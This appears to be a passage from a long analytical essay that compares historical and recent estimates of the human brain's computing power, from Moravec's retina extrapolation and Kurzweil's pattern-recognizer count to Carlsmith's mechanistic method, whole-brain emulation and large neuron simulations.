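|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in neurons compared with switching in computer circuits | None | 10^12 |
| 1988 | Retina, 10^9 | 10,000 (neuron count) | 10^13 |
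| 1998 | Retina, 10^9 | 100,000 (volume) | 10^14 |
| 2000 | Retina, 10^9 | 75,000 (weight) | 7.5 × 10^13 |

In the switching method of the 1976 essay, Moravec measured computing power by the information that a machine's changes of state produce. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely next states, each move produces log₂ N bits. Every microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out any of 32 instructions on any of 16 registers and any of about 262,000 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond (27 million bits per second). Many sequences of instructions lead to the same state, so he lowered the result to at most 10 million bits per second.

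Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to change state a thousand times per second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He called this about a million times the power of a PDP-10, although his figures give about four million. A million PDP-10s, each running a million instructions per second, give his estimate of 10^12 instructions per second.

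The brain's figure in this comparison is much too high by Moravec's own measure, under which a predictable change produces little information. A neuron that fires once per second on average, the top of the range Carlsmith prefers, is silent in 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so its behavior is almost always predictable. It produces about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, which lowers the brain's total by a factor of almost 90. Moravec's measure also treats a neuron as a simple switch and leaves out the work of combining thousands of inputs, which biases the figure downward.

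The essay also contains an early version of the argument from vision. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. At ten images per second, the visual system would then apply 10,000 operations per second to a complete picture of a million points. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to such a picture, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to 100,000, reasoning that a computer needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture.

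In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of a million in two different ways. The two calculations agree less closely than this suggests, because one covers the whole brain and the other only the visual system, and the reduction for vision was a guess.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, was unconvinced. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argued that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also thought that computers a billion times as powerful might not be enough with the ideas AI researchers then had. McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own numbers. If a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow, it could still fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds,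 or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so by McCarthy's reasoning he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, only very slowly.

Moravec's 1978 essay gives a partial answer. A vision program for his robot vehicle took several minutes to process each image, and he often had to run it on tens of images to tell whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have taken days or weeks to test. Slow computers therefore made it slower to find good programs as well as to run them. But in arguing this, Moravec concedes McCarthy's main point that nobody yet had the program. An estimate of the speed needed to run it couldn't show that faster computers would be enough to find it.

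The later form of Moravec's retina calculation appeared in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He put the retina at a billion operations per second, scaled up by neuron count and got 10 trillion for the brain. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is 1,000 and the total should be 1 trillion. Moravec instead used a factor of 10,000. He repeated both estimates in *The Universal Robot* (1991), equating them to the power of one Cray 2 supercomputer and ten thousand Cray 2s, but he did not explain the extra factor of ten there or in his 2004 account.

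Moravec may have chosen a factor of 10,000 partly because estimates of the number of neurons in the brain varied widely at the time. The textbook that Merkle used put the number between 10 billion and a trillion, so Merkle's ratio of brain to retina runs from 100 to 10,000, and his estimate for the brain from 10^12 to 10^14. A count near the top of that range would justify Moravec's factor. He may instead have compromised between the ratio of 1,000 by neuron count and 100,000 by volume, since 10,000 is halfway between them in orders of magnitude.

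In the 1990s Moravec switched to scaling by volume and got 10^14. His figure for the retina hadn't changed, so the new scaling rule accounts for the entire tenfold rise. If he had scaled only by the neuron counts he published in 1998, he would have got 10^12, the same as his 1974 estimate.

### Chess, memory and single neurons

Moravec offered several checks on the result. The best known uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million chess positions per second. Moravec estimated that chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position:

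200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 per second, or about 3 million MIPS

That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the extrapolation from the retina.

Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's computing power were 10^13 instructions per second, his efficiency would have to be about a third, and if it were 10^16, about one part in 3,000. Chess is a recent invention that uses abilities evolved for other purposes, so any of these could be right. The 3 million MIPS also reflects the software of 1997 more than it reflects chess itself. Programs on ordinary phones now play much better than Kasparov did, with far less computing power than Deep Blue's chips supplied. Repeating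 the check with one of those programs would give a far lower efficiency for the same brain.

Moravec also checked his estimate by comparing memory with speed. He had noticed that computers throughout history tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a computer could run through its entire memory in about a second. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte. That gives 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS.

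The one-byte figure is a guess, and the ratio of memory to speed describes what customers bought. Moravec explained that buyers kept the two in step by asking whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory. His examples are four early Macintosh models that all ran at half a MIPS but had between an eighth of a megabyte and four megabytes of memory, so their ratios differ by up to a factor of 32. He also listed machines that depart from the rule altogether, such as video processors, which have little memory for their speed, and time-lapse security cameras, which have a lot.

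Later hardware is far from Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. A top-end AI chip of 2025 has 288 gigabytes of memory, less than 0.3 percent of what the ratio calls for at the chip's speed. Moravec suggested that the ratio suits machines that have to interact with people at human speed. That is a reason to design a robot that way, but it is not evidence about how fast a brain computes.

Moravec also compared robots with animals. At about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, a 100-MIPS robot vehicle has roughly the mental power of a housefly with 100,000 neurons. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he likened 10-MIPS factory robots to insects because both manage familiar routes but fail at small surprises. Ants on a scent trail can end up walking in circles, and a robot can get lost when a bar code is shifted. This check at least compares behaviour directly, but the match depends on which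 abilities are compared. Factory robots of the 1990s could read bar codes, which flies can't do, but they couldn't land on a moving surface or find food in a strange building. Even a good match for insects would leave most of the extrapolation to the human brain untested.

Later figures support Moravec's remark that 1,000 instructions per second are too few to simulate a real neuron. According to Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, Eugene Izhikevich's simple 2003 model of a spiking neuron takes 13 FLOP to simulate a millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. At those rates, simulating 100 billion neurons would take about 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s respectively, not counting computation at synapses.

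Moravec's estimate of 10^14 therefore depends on somebody finding efficient programs for whole groups of neurons. In the essay published by Edge, he accepted that modelling neurons individually would raise the computing needed, "maybe a lot". But he argued that with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain, nobody would have to discover those programs, and the machine could be built through very large-scale simulation.

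## Estimates that count neurons, synapses and finer biology

Kurzweil and Moravec both assumed that a program can do the work of a group of neurons without modelling each one. Many researchers doubt this, mainly because nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do. By contrast, engineers could replace the retina with edge detectors because physiologists had already worked out what signals it sends. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crustaceans, told Carlsmith that researchers need to know what a circuit is doing before they can tell which of its details matter.

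An estimate based on modelling the cells does not require a theory of what the neocortex computes. If every model neuron responds to its inputs as the real one would, the whole network should do what the brain does.

Work on simpler systems also suggests caution about leaving out biological detail. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulated worms can now reproduce specific behaviours, but as of 2020 nobody had built one that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, where they could observe and alter any part. The methods turned up interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. A neuroscientist who uses the same methods to decide which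 parts of a brain circuit to ignore could therefore easily be wrong.

These examples don't show that matching the brain takes more computing power than Moravec thought. Computing power doesn't seem to be what holds back the simulated worm, for example. But they do show that nobody can yet prove a simplification safe, so an expert's answer depends a good deal on where they start. Some start with simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith points out that anyone who demands proof against complexity is unlikely to get it, and he distinguishes how scientists should study the brain from how to bet now on what they will find.

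### Counting spikes at synapses

The simplest estimate of this kind counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Merkle took 10^15 synapses and 10 spikes per second, and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. Kurzweil's early figure of 2 × 10^16 came from the same sort of sum. In 1998, the year of Moravec's estimate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a higher one:

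10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 spikes per second × 5 bits per spike = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom treated each bit as an operation and estimated 10^17, a thousand times Moravec's figure. This makes it look as though working with whole groups of neurons lowered Moravec's estimate by a factor of a thousand.

Moravec's shortcut saves much less computing when the spike rate is realistic. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if he deliberately understated the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Bostrom's rate of 100 is therefore impossible as an average. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, with one operation per spike at each synapse, Bostrom's synapse count gives 5 ×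 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 operations per second, about as many as Moravec's shortcut requires.

Electrodes often record higher firing rates than Lennie's budget allows, but they may pick up the most active cells and miss the less active ones. According to one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in the visual cortex of cats may be nearly silent.

Merkle had also tried an energy calculation, with less success. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre along an insulated axon. If the brain spends 10 watts on this, its impulses can travel a combined 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. To convert distance into synapses, he reasoned that a person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second, long enough for a signal to pass through at most 100 synapses and travel about 100 millimetres. He therefore allowed one synapse per millimetre, which gave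 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, close to his direct count.

However, the spacing of one synapse per millimetre is wrong. A signal that crosses 100 synapses in a row has passed through 100 neurons, each of which also sent it to thousands of synapses off the direct path. At that spacing, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would need an axon ten metres long. Lennie's version is more useful because it limits only the number of spikes and leaves the number of synapses to be measured anatomically.

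### Carlsmith's budget for a synapse

Carlsmith calls his version of this approach the mechanistic method. His rule for what to include is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model therefore has to reproduce each cell's signalling and can leave out the rest. He splits the budget into four parts:

total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

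For synaptic transmission, he starts with 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second and allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each. The low figure covers a single addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, since one study of synapses found that their strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and others suggest fewer.

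The high figure allows for more complicated behavior at the synapse. A spike changes the receiving cell's voltage gradually, because the channels it opens take time to close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to follow this response over 20 milliseconds. Synapses also often fail to release any chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith expects that imitating this randomness would take little computation, and most models of neural networks leave it out, but Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain uses it in more complicated ways. The estimate for transmission is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

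All these figures count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a step of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of Carlsmith's range even before any other computation is counted. This choice affects the estimate more than most of the biological details do. Skipping idle synapses seems reasonable when estimating what the task requires, because adding zero changes nothing. But if something inside a synapse keeps changing between spikes in a way that affects later signals, the larger estimate may be the right one.

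### How much does a neuron compute?

A neuron has thousands of synapses, each receiving a spike about once per second or less, while a model may have to compute a thousand times per second whether the neuron fires. The model may therefore have to process synaptic spikes and compute firing roughly equally often. The computing power required then depends on the model of the neuron, and Carlsmith compares several, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

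| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates one cortical neuron | 10 million | 1 ms | 10^21 |

A simple threshold unit outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Its output represents a firing rate, so it leaves out individual spikes. The best argument for modeling neurons this way is that modern AI systems consist largely of such units and can do very complex tasks. Designers can also replace the threshold with another simple curve without losing much, so the exact way a neuron turns input into output may not matter much. Models nearly as simple predict the responses of retinal cells well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister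 described one whose predictions had a correlation of 80 percent with real cells' responses to a film. The cells' own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90 percent.

Threshold units are useful in AI, but that doesn't show that neurons work the same way. Some neurons also depend on precise timing, which threshold units discard. Cells in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If such precision were common across the brain, a 10-millisecond time step would be far too coarse.

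Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model uses two equations to produce individual spikes. It can imitate many kinds of real neuron, including the common type that fires rapidly when a stimulus begins and then slows down. The simplest version of the older integrate-and-fire model, in which inputs add up until the cell fires and resets, can't reproduce this slowing. Izhikevich argues that his equations differ from a class of detailed models only by a change of coordinates. The main objection is that his model treats the cell as a single point, although in a real neuron it can matter which dendrites the inputs arrive on and which inputs arrive together.

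The **Hodgkin-Huxley model**, which dates from the 1950s, describes the currents through a cell's membrane. Marder and her colleagues have used models of this type to reproduce the rhythms of the crustacean stomach. But she noted that the real circuit moves smoothly from one rhythm to another, and most models can't. This is an argument for including more detail, because the biology that a simpler model leaves out may keep the circuit working when conditions change.

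On the other side, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the same circuit and found that very different settings for the cells and synapses could produce nearly the same rhythm. The exact values evidently don't matter much to the output. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, objected more generally that he found it hard to think of any computation for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be a useful building block and something simpler would not.

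The strongest evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to model comes from work that David Beniaguev and colleagues posted in 2020. They took a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond from its synaptic inputs. The network that succeeded had seven layers and takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run, so running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from one type of synaptic receptor, called NMDA. When the team removed its effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

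That result gives an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate the cell, because a better search might find a smaller network, as Beniaguev and colleagues expected. The network was also imitating another computer model, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living neuron. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed pyramidal cell model with a two-layer network. The computation needed therefore depends heavily on how exact the imitation has to be. Even a perfect imitation wouldn't show that a neuron can do everything the network can. A supercomputer that predicts a hurricane can do many things that the hurricane can't. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a real cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, but Christiano was very sceptical that one could learn it.

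### Dendrites and the limits of branching

The disagreement about how much computing a neuron does is mostly about dendrites. A dendrite can produce its own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. In recordings from live rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Energy is scarce in the brain, so a process that uses so much of it would be unlikely to survive evolution if it did nothing.

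Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why dendrites might still add little to the computation required. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them up, which takes 1,000 FLOP, and then applies a response curve, for which Carlsmith allows 10, making 1,010 in total. A model with ten branches adds up 100 inputs on each branch, applies a curve to each sum, and combines the ten results in the cell body in the same way, for a total of 1,120. Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more of these separate sums than it has inputs, and modelling them can't raise the total by more than a factor of about 11.

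The argument holds for a model that processes every input at every step, but Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second per synapse, 1,000 synapses receive about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If ten branches each have to apply a curve every millisecond, they need 100 FLOP, far more than the synapses. With 100 branches, the total rises about a thousandfold. A program could avoid some of this by updating a branch only when a spike reaches it, but nobody has shown that this would be accurate enough.

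Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary and uses its 10^17 FLOP/s as the top of his range for firing decisions. His impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view, perhaps a majority, would agree that it is more than enough. But he acknowledges that the people willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower numbers. Several experts also said that views on the question, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling or training.

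### Learning and other signals

A machine that matched everything people can do would have to learn new skills as well as use old ones, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike arrival for learning. In the simplest theories, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation, the method that trains most AI systems, works backwards through the network to find how each connection should change. It takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so it would only double the estimate. In more elaborate theories, each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that this might multiply the computation by anything from 2 to 30.

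Many of the changes involved in learning are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each such event took a great deal of computation to model, there would be too few of them to add much to the total. Kording suggested that learning may take more computation because the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels than synapses. If he is right, counting FLOP per spike at synapses is the wrong way to estimate the computation needed for learning.

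The brain also has signals that bypass ordinary synapses. Carlsmith doesn't dispute that some of them matter, but doubts that they add much to the computing power required. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of neurons at once. In one part of the brain, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical contacts between neurons are harder to dismiss. They are rarer than ordinary synapses, but a model might have to update them at every time step, so they would need to be about a thousand times rarer than synapses to be negligible.

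### Carlsmith's range and what could move it

Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. For the kind of brain model he considers best supported, his median guess is about 10^15. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 percent. He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from one part of the brain, such as Moravec's.

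These are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he describes the limits of the range as "neither principled nor fully independent". He started with one FLOP per spike and found that a hundred times as much would also cover most theories of learning and the Hodgkin-Huxley model. This is largely why the ranges for transmission, firing decisions and learning are nearly the same.

His low odds for anything above 10^21 rest partly on physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, then matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Real neurons seem to operate far from this limit, since a typical spike in the cortex releases over ten billion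 times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. The assumption that one FLOP can replace each step is less certain, because living tissue can easily do some things that take a digital computer many operations to simulate.

There is also good reason to think the range is too high. Suppose engineers who didn't understand a V100, a chip popular for AI in 2020, tried to estimate its computing power by the mechanistic method. They would find about 2 × 10^10 transistors that can switch 10^9 times per second, and at one FLOP per switch they would estimate that matching the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high because it treats every transistor switch as a full calculation.

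Neurons may be similar, since they are unreliable and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If ten numbers can describe that activity, a program might need to track only those ten. This is the best support that cell-level research offers for Kurzweil's and Moravec's approach of modelling groups of neurons. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine how much computation it takes to calculate the next ten numbers from the last ten, and the chip example doesn't show how much computation this approach would save in modelling a brain.

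### Emulating a whole brain

Whole brain emulation is a harder target than matching the brain's abilities. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it, with a rough estimate of the computing power needed at each level of detail. The table below shows five of the levels.

| Level of detail | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
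| Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 10^18 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | States of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at a workshop on brain emulation, most seemed to expect the right level of detail to fall somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. People who attend such a workshop probably care more about fine detail than people who only want a machine to do the same jobs as a brain.

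The roadmap's figure for a spiking network is a thousand times Carlsmith's median, even though both describe neurons that exchange spikes. They differ mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom's method updates every synapse a thousand times per second. Carlsmith suspects that Sandberg and Bostrom also made an arithmetic error, because 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they give.

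Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain. Scaling that by the number of neurons gives about 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range. They say that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still an open question, as it was in 2008.

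Lack of data is an even bigger obstacle, and it weakens Moravec's suggestion that large-scale simulation would make it unnecessary to discover the brain's programs. A simulation still needs the wiring diagram and the properties of the cells. Researchers can now record from about a million cortical neurons in a mouse, but they have never captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of mapping a neuron's connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammal neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish.

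### The largest simulations so far

Computers can already simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the nodes' peak. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic, but the machine has to look up the spike's targets in scattered parts of memory. Messages between processes also average only 357 bytes, while the supercomputer's interconnect works best with packets of several thousand bytes.

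The speed of 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s is not a measurement of what a brain needs, which also depends on how long the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. Large simulations usually run slower than real time. In 2009 a group that included IBM researchers estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

The LineShine model is also much simpler than a brain. It uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Its wiring follows brain scans only at the level of small blocks of tissue, and the program draws synapse strengths at random. The whole model has fewer synapses than the 164 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the neocortex alone. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to say how they should. Fixed synapses also save memory, because when a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its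 connections from a stored random seed instead of looking them up. Izhikevich had done the same in his own large simulation because he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses. A model that learned would lose this saving, since it would have to store how each synapse had changed.

Feng and colleagues' model produces spike patterns that resemble those of a resting brain, with or without epilepsy. It doesn't recognise faces or hold a conversation, and making it faster wouldn't change that. Another group has used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which is fewer than 600 synapses per neuron.

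Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computing power. A simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, had 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes and ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, again less than 2 percent of the machine's capacity. A human brain has over 9,000 times as many neurons, and simulating them in the same detail would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s just to match the speed of the mouse simulation. Each neuron on Fugaku used nearly 3,000 times as many FLOP/s as each neuron on LineShine, which is roughly the ratio between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates. This is only a rough comparison of how much computation the extra detail requires, because the two simulations may have been slower than real time by different amounts.

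### Why recent papers still disagree

Estimates published in 2025 and 2026 vary as widely as the older ones. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, to estimate how many brains' worth of computing the world's energy could support. He says the range depends on what counts as an operation. Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and including dendrites, slow chemical signals and glia raises the total.

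The explanation fits dendrites better than it does the rest. Carlsmith also considered chemical signals and glia, and concluded that they are too slow, too imprecise or too low in energy use to add much. Sharma calls his figure a rough yardstick and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. But his choice of figure greatly affects his results. If all the energy the world now uses went to computing, he estimates that it would support about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is enough for 2 billion brains at his preferred figure, or 200 billion at Moravec's.

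Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give a much higher estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that figure, the same energy would support only about 3 million brains. They propose that the brain's basic unit is a "neural sphere", a small group of neurons arranged to use as little energy as possible, and they don't count spikes at synapses. In their simulations, a sphere of five or ten neurons can settle into many different repeating patterns of activity, depending on when each neuron first fires. They treat these patterns as a way for the brain to store and process information, which gives each sphere far more capacity than its synapses alone would suggest.

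There are good reasons to doubt the result. The simulated spheres received no outside input while they ran, but a real cortical neuron constantly receives input from thousands of others, which could easily disrupt such delicate patterns. Ma and Guo also cite energy in support of their estimate, since it would make the brain up to 79 percent as efficient as Landauer's principle allows. That figure is instead a reason to doubt the estimate, because a single spike uses billions of times the minimum energy for one bit, and a brain made of such wasteful parts is very unlikely to come that close to the physical limit.

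## Whether the two 10^14 figures support each other

Moravec and Kurzweil reached 10^14 by different methods, Moravec by scaling up from the retina and Kurzweil by counting pattern recognizers. Kurzweil treated the agreement as support for his estimate. In *How to Create a Mind* he wrote that Moravec's figure "matches my own assessment", and the question-and-answer page for the book presents the two results together. He had argued in 2005 that similar answers from different methods corroborate the approach.

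Agreement between two estimates supports them if their methods could easily have disagreed. Two surveyors who shared a stretched tape, for example, would agree on the wrong length for a field. Kurzweil and Moravec shared some important assumptions, and Kurzweil had known Moravec's answer for years before he made his estimate by counting pattern recognizers.

### The neocortex and the whole brain

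Kurzweil's estimate of 9 × 10^13 calculations per second covers only the neocortex, while Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second covers the whole brain. Kurzweil compares the two without adjusting either. Converting them to the same scope requires deciding whether computation scales with mass or with the number of neurons.

| | Neocortex | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 9 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 by mass, 2.6 × 10^14 by neuron count |
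| Moravec | 8 × 10^13 by mass, 2 × 10^13 by neuron count | 10^14 |

If the figures are converted by mass, using the neocortex's 80 percent share of the brain, they agree to within about 12 percent. Converting by neuron count means either multiplying Kurzweil's 3,000 calculations per neuron by the brain's 86 billion neurons, or scaling Moravec's figure down to the 16 billion of those neurons that are in the cortex. Kurzweil's figure is then between 2.6 and 5 times as high as Moravec's.

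Most of this difference comes from the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Moravec's rule of scaling by volume gives it about 10^13 instructions per second. But in 2005 Kurzweil used a model of a patch of cerebellum that needed 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron. At that rate the whole cerebellum would need 7 × 10^14 calculations per second, 70 times the figure from Moravec's rule and nearly eight times Kurzweil's figure for the neocortex. The two totals match partly because Kurzweil's total excludes the cerebellum.

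Kurzweil has a reason for doing so, since *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the cerebellum as a store of scripts for movements, such as signing one's name or catching a ball, and gives the neocortex the biggest role in higher-order functions. A machine that only had to reason and talk might not need those scripts. Moravec, however, was estimating the computing power needed to run a robot that could do everything a person does, so his figure has to cover these movements too.

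### Operations per neuron

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, and Kurzweil's to 3,000 calculations per second for each of 30 billion. Kurzweil's higher figure per neuron and lower neuron count nearly cancel, so the totals are within about 10 percent of each other, although the estimates behind them differ by about a factor of three.

A factor of three is still close by the standards of the subject, as a list of the figures for a single neuron shows.

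| Estimate | Operations per second for each neuron |
|---|---|
| Moravec, neurons in the retina | 10 |
| Moravec, whole brain | 1,000 |
| Kurzweil, neocortex (2012) | 3,000 |
| Kurzweil, patch of cerebellum (2005) | 10,000 |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13,000 |
| Kurzweil, whole brain (1992) | 200,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 1.2 million |

The top row is the main problem for Kurzweil's estimate, because the retina is the only tissue for which Moravec had software that did a comparable job. The retina has about 100 neurons for each axon in the optic nerve, which is the same size as Kurzweil's units. For such a group, Moravec's evidence gives 1,000 operations per second, while Kurzweil's estimate is 300,000.

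Moravec closes most of that gap by assuming that a typical brain neuron does 100 times as much computing as a retinal one because it is larger. If he had scaled by neuron count, he would have got 10^12, about a hundredth of Kurzweil's total. The agreement therefore depends on Moravec's assumption about size and Kurzweil's figure of 3,000, the least well supported steps in their calculations.

Kurzweil could reply that weight is a better basis for comparison. Moravec's later version of the retina calculation gives 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue. If the neocortex weighs 1,200 grams, 80 percent of a 1,500-gram brain, Kurzweil's estimate works out to 75,000 MIPS per gram. The two figures are close, and Kurzweil didn't use weight to get his. But the 1,200 grams include the wiring beneath the neocortex, which Kurzweil doesn't count as recognizers, so it is hard to say why the two figures should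 be equal.

### The same level of description

In his essay published by Edge, Moravec estimates a few hundred thousand calculations per second for a few hundred neurons, which is close to Kurzweil's estimate for one recognizer. Moravec's 1998 paper uses somewhat larger groups of a thousand neurons. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, each group gets 1 MIPS, which he says is enough for a vision program to track a white line. Ten of Kurzweil's recognizers, which also contain a thousand neurons in total, get 3 MIPS.

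Both men also used similar software to estimate the computation needed to replace such a group. Moravec relied mainly on robot vision, but he cited programs for reading text and recognising speech as further evidence of what a given amount of computing could do. One was Sphinx II, which a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. It detected words with Markov models, the same family of techniques that Kurzweil was using for speech and later drew on for his figure of 3,000 calculations. The leader of the Sphinx group, Raj Reddy, was the founding director of the institute where Moravec worked, and he later endorsed Kurzweil's book.

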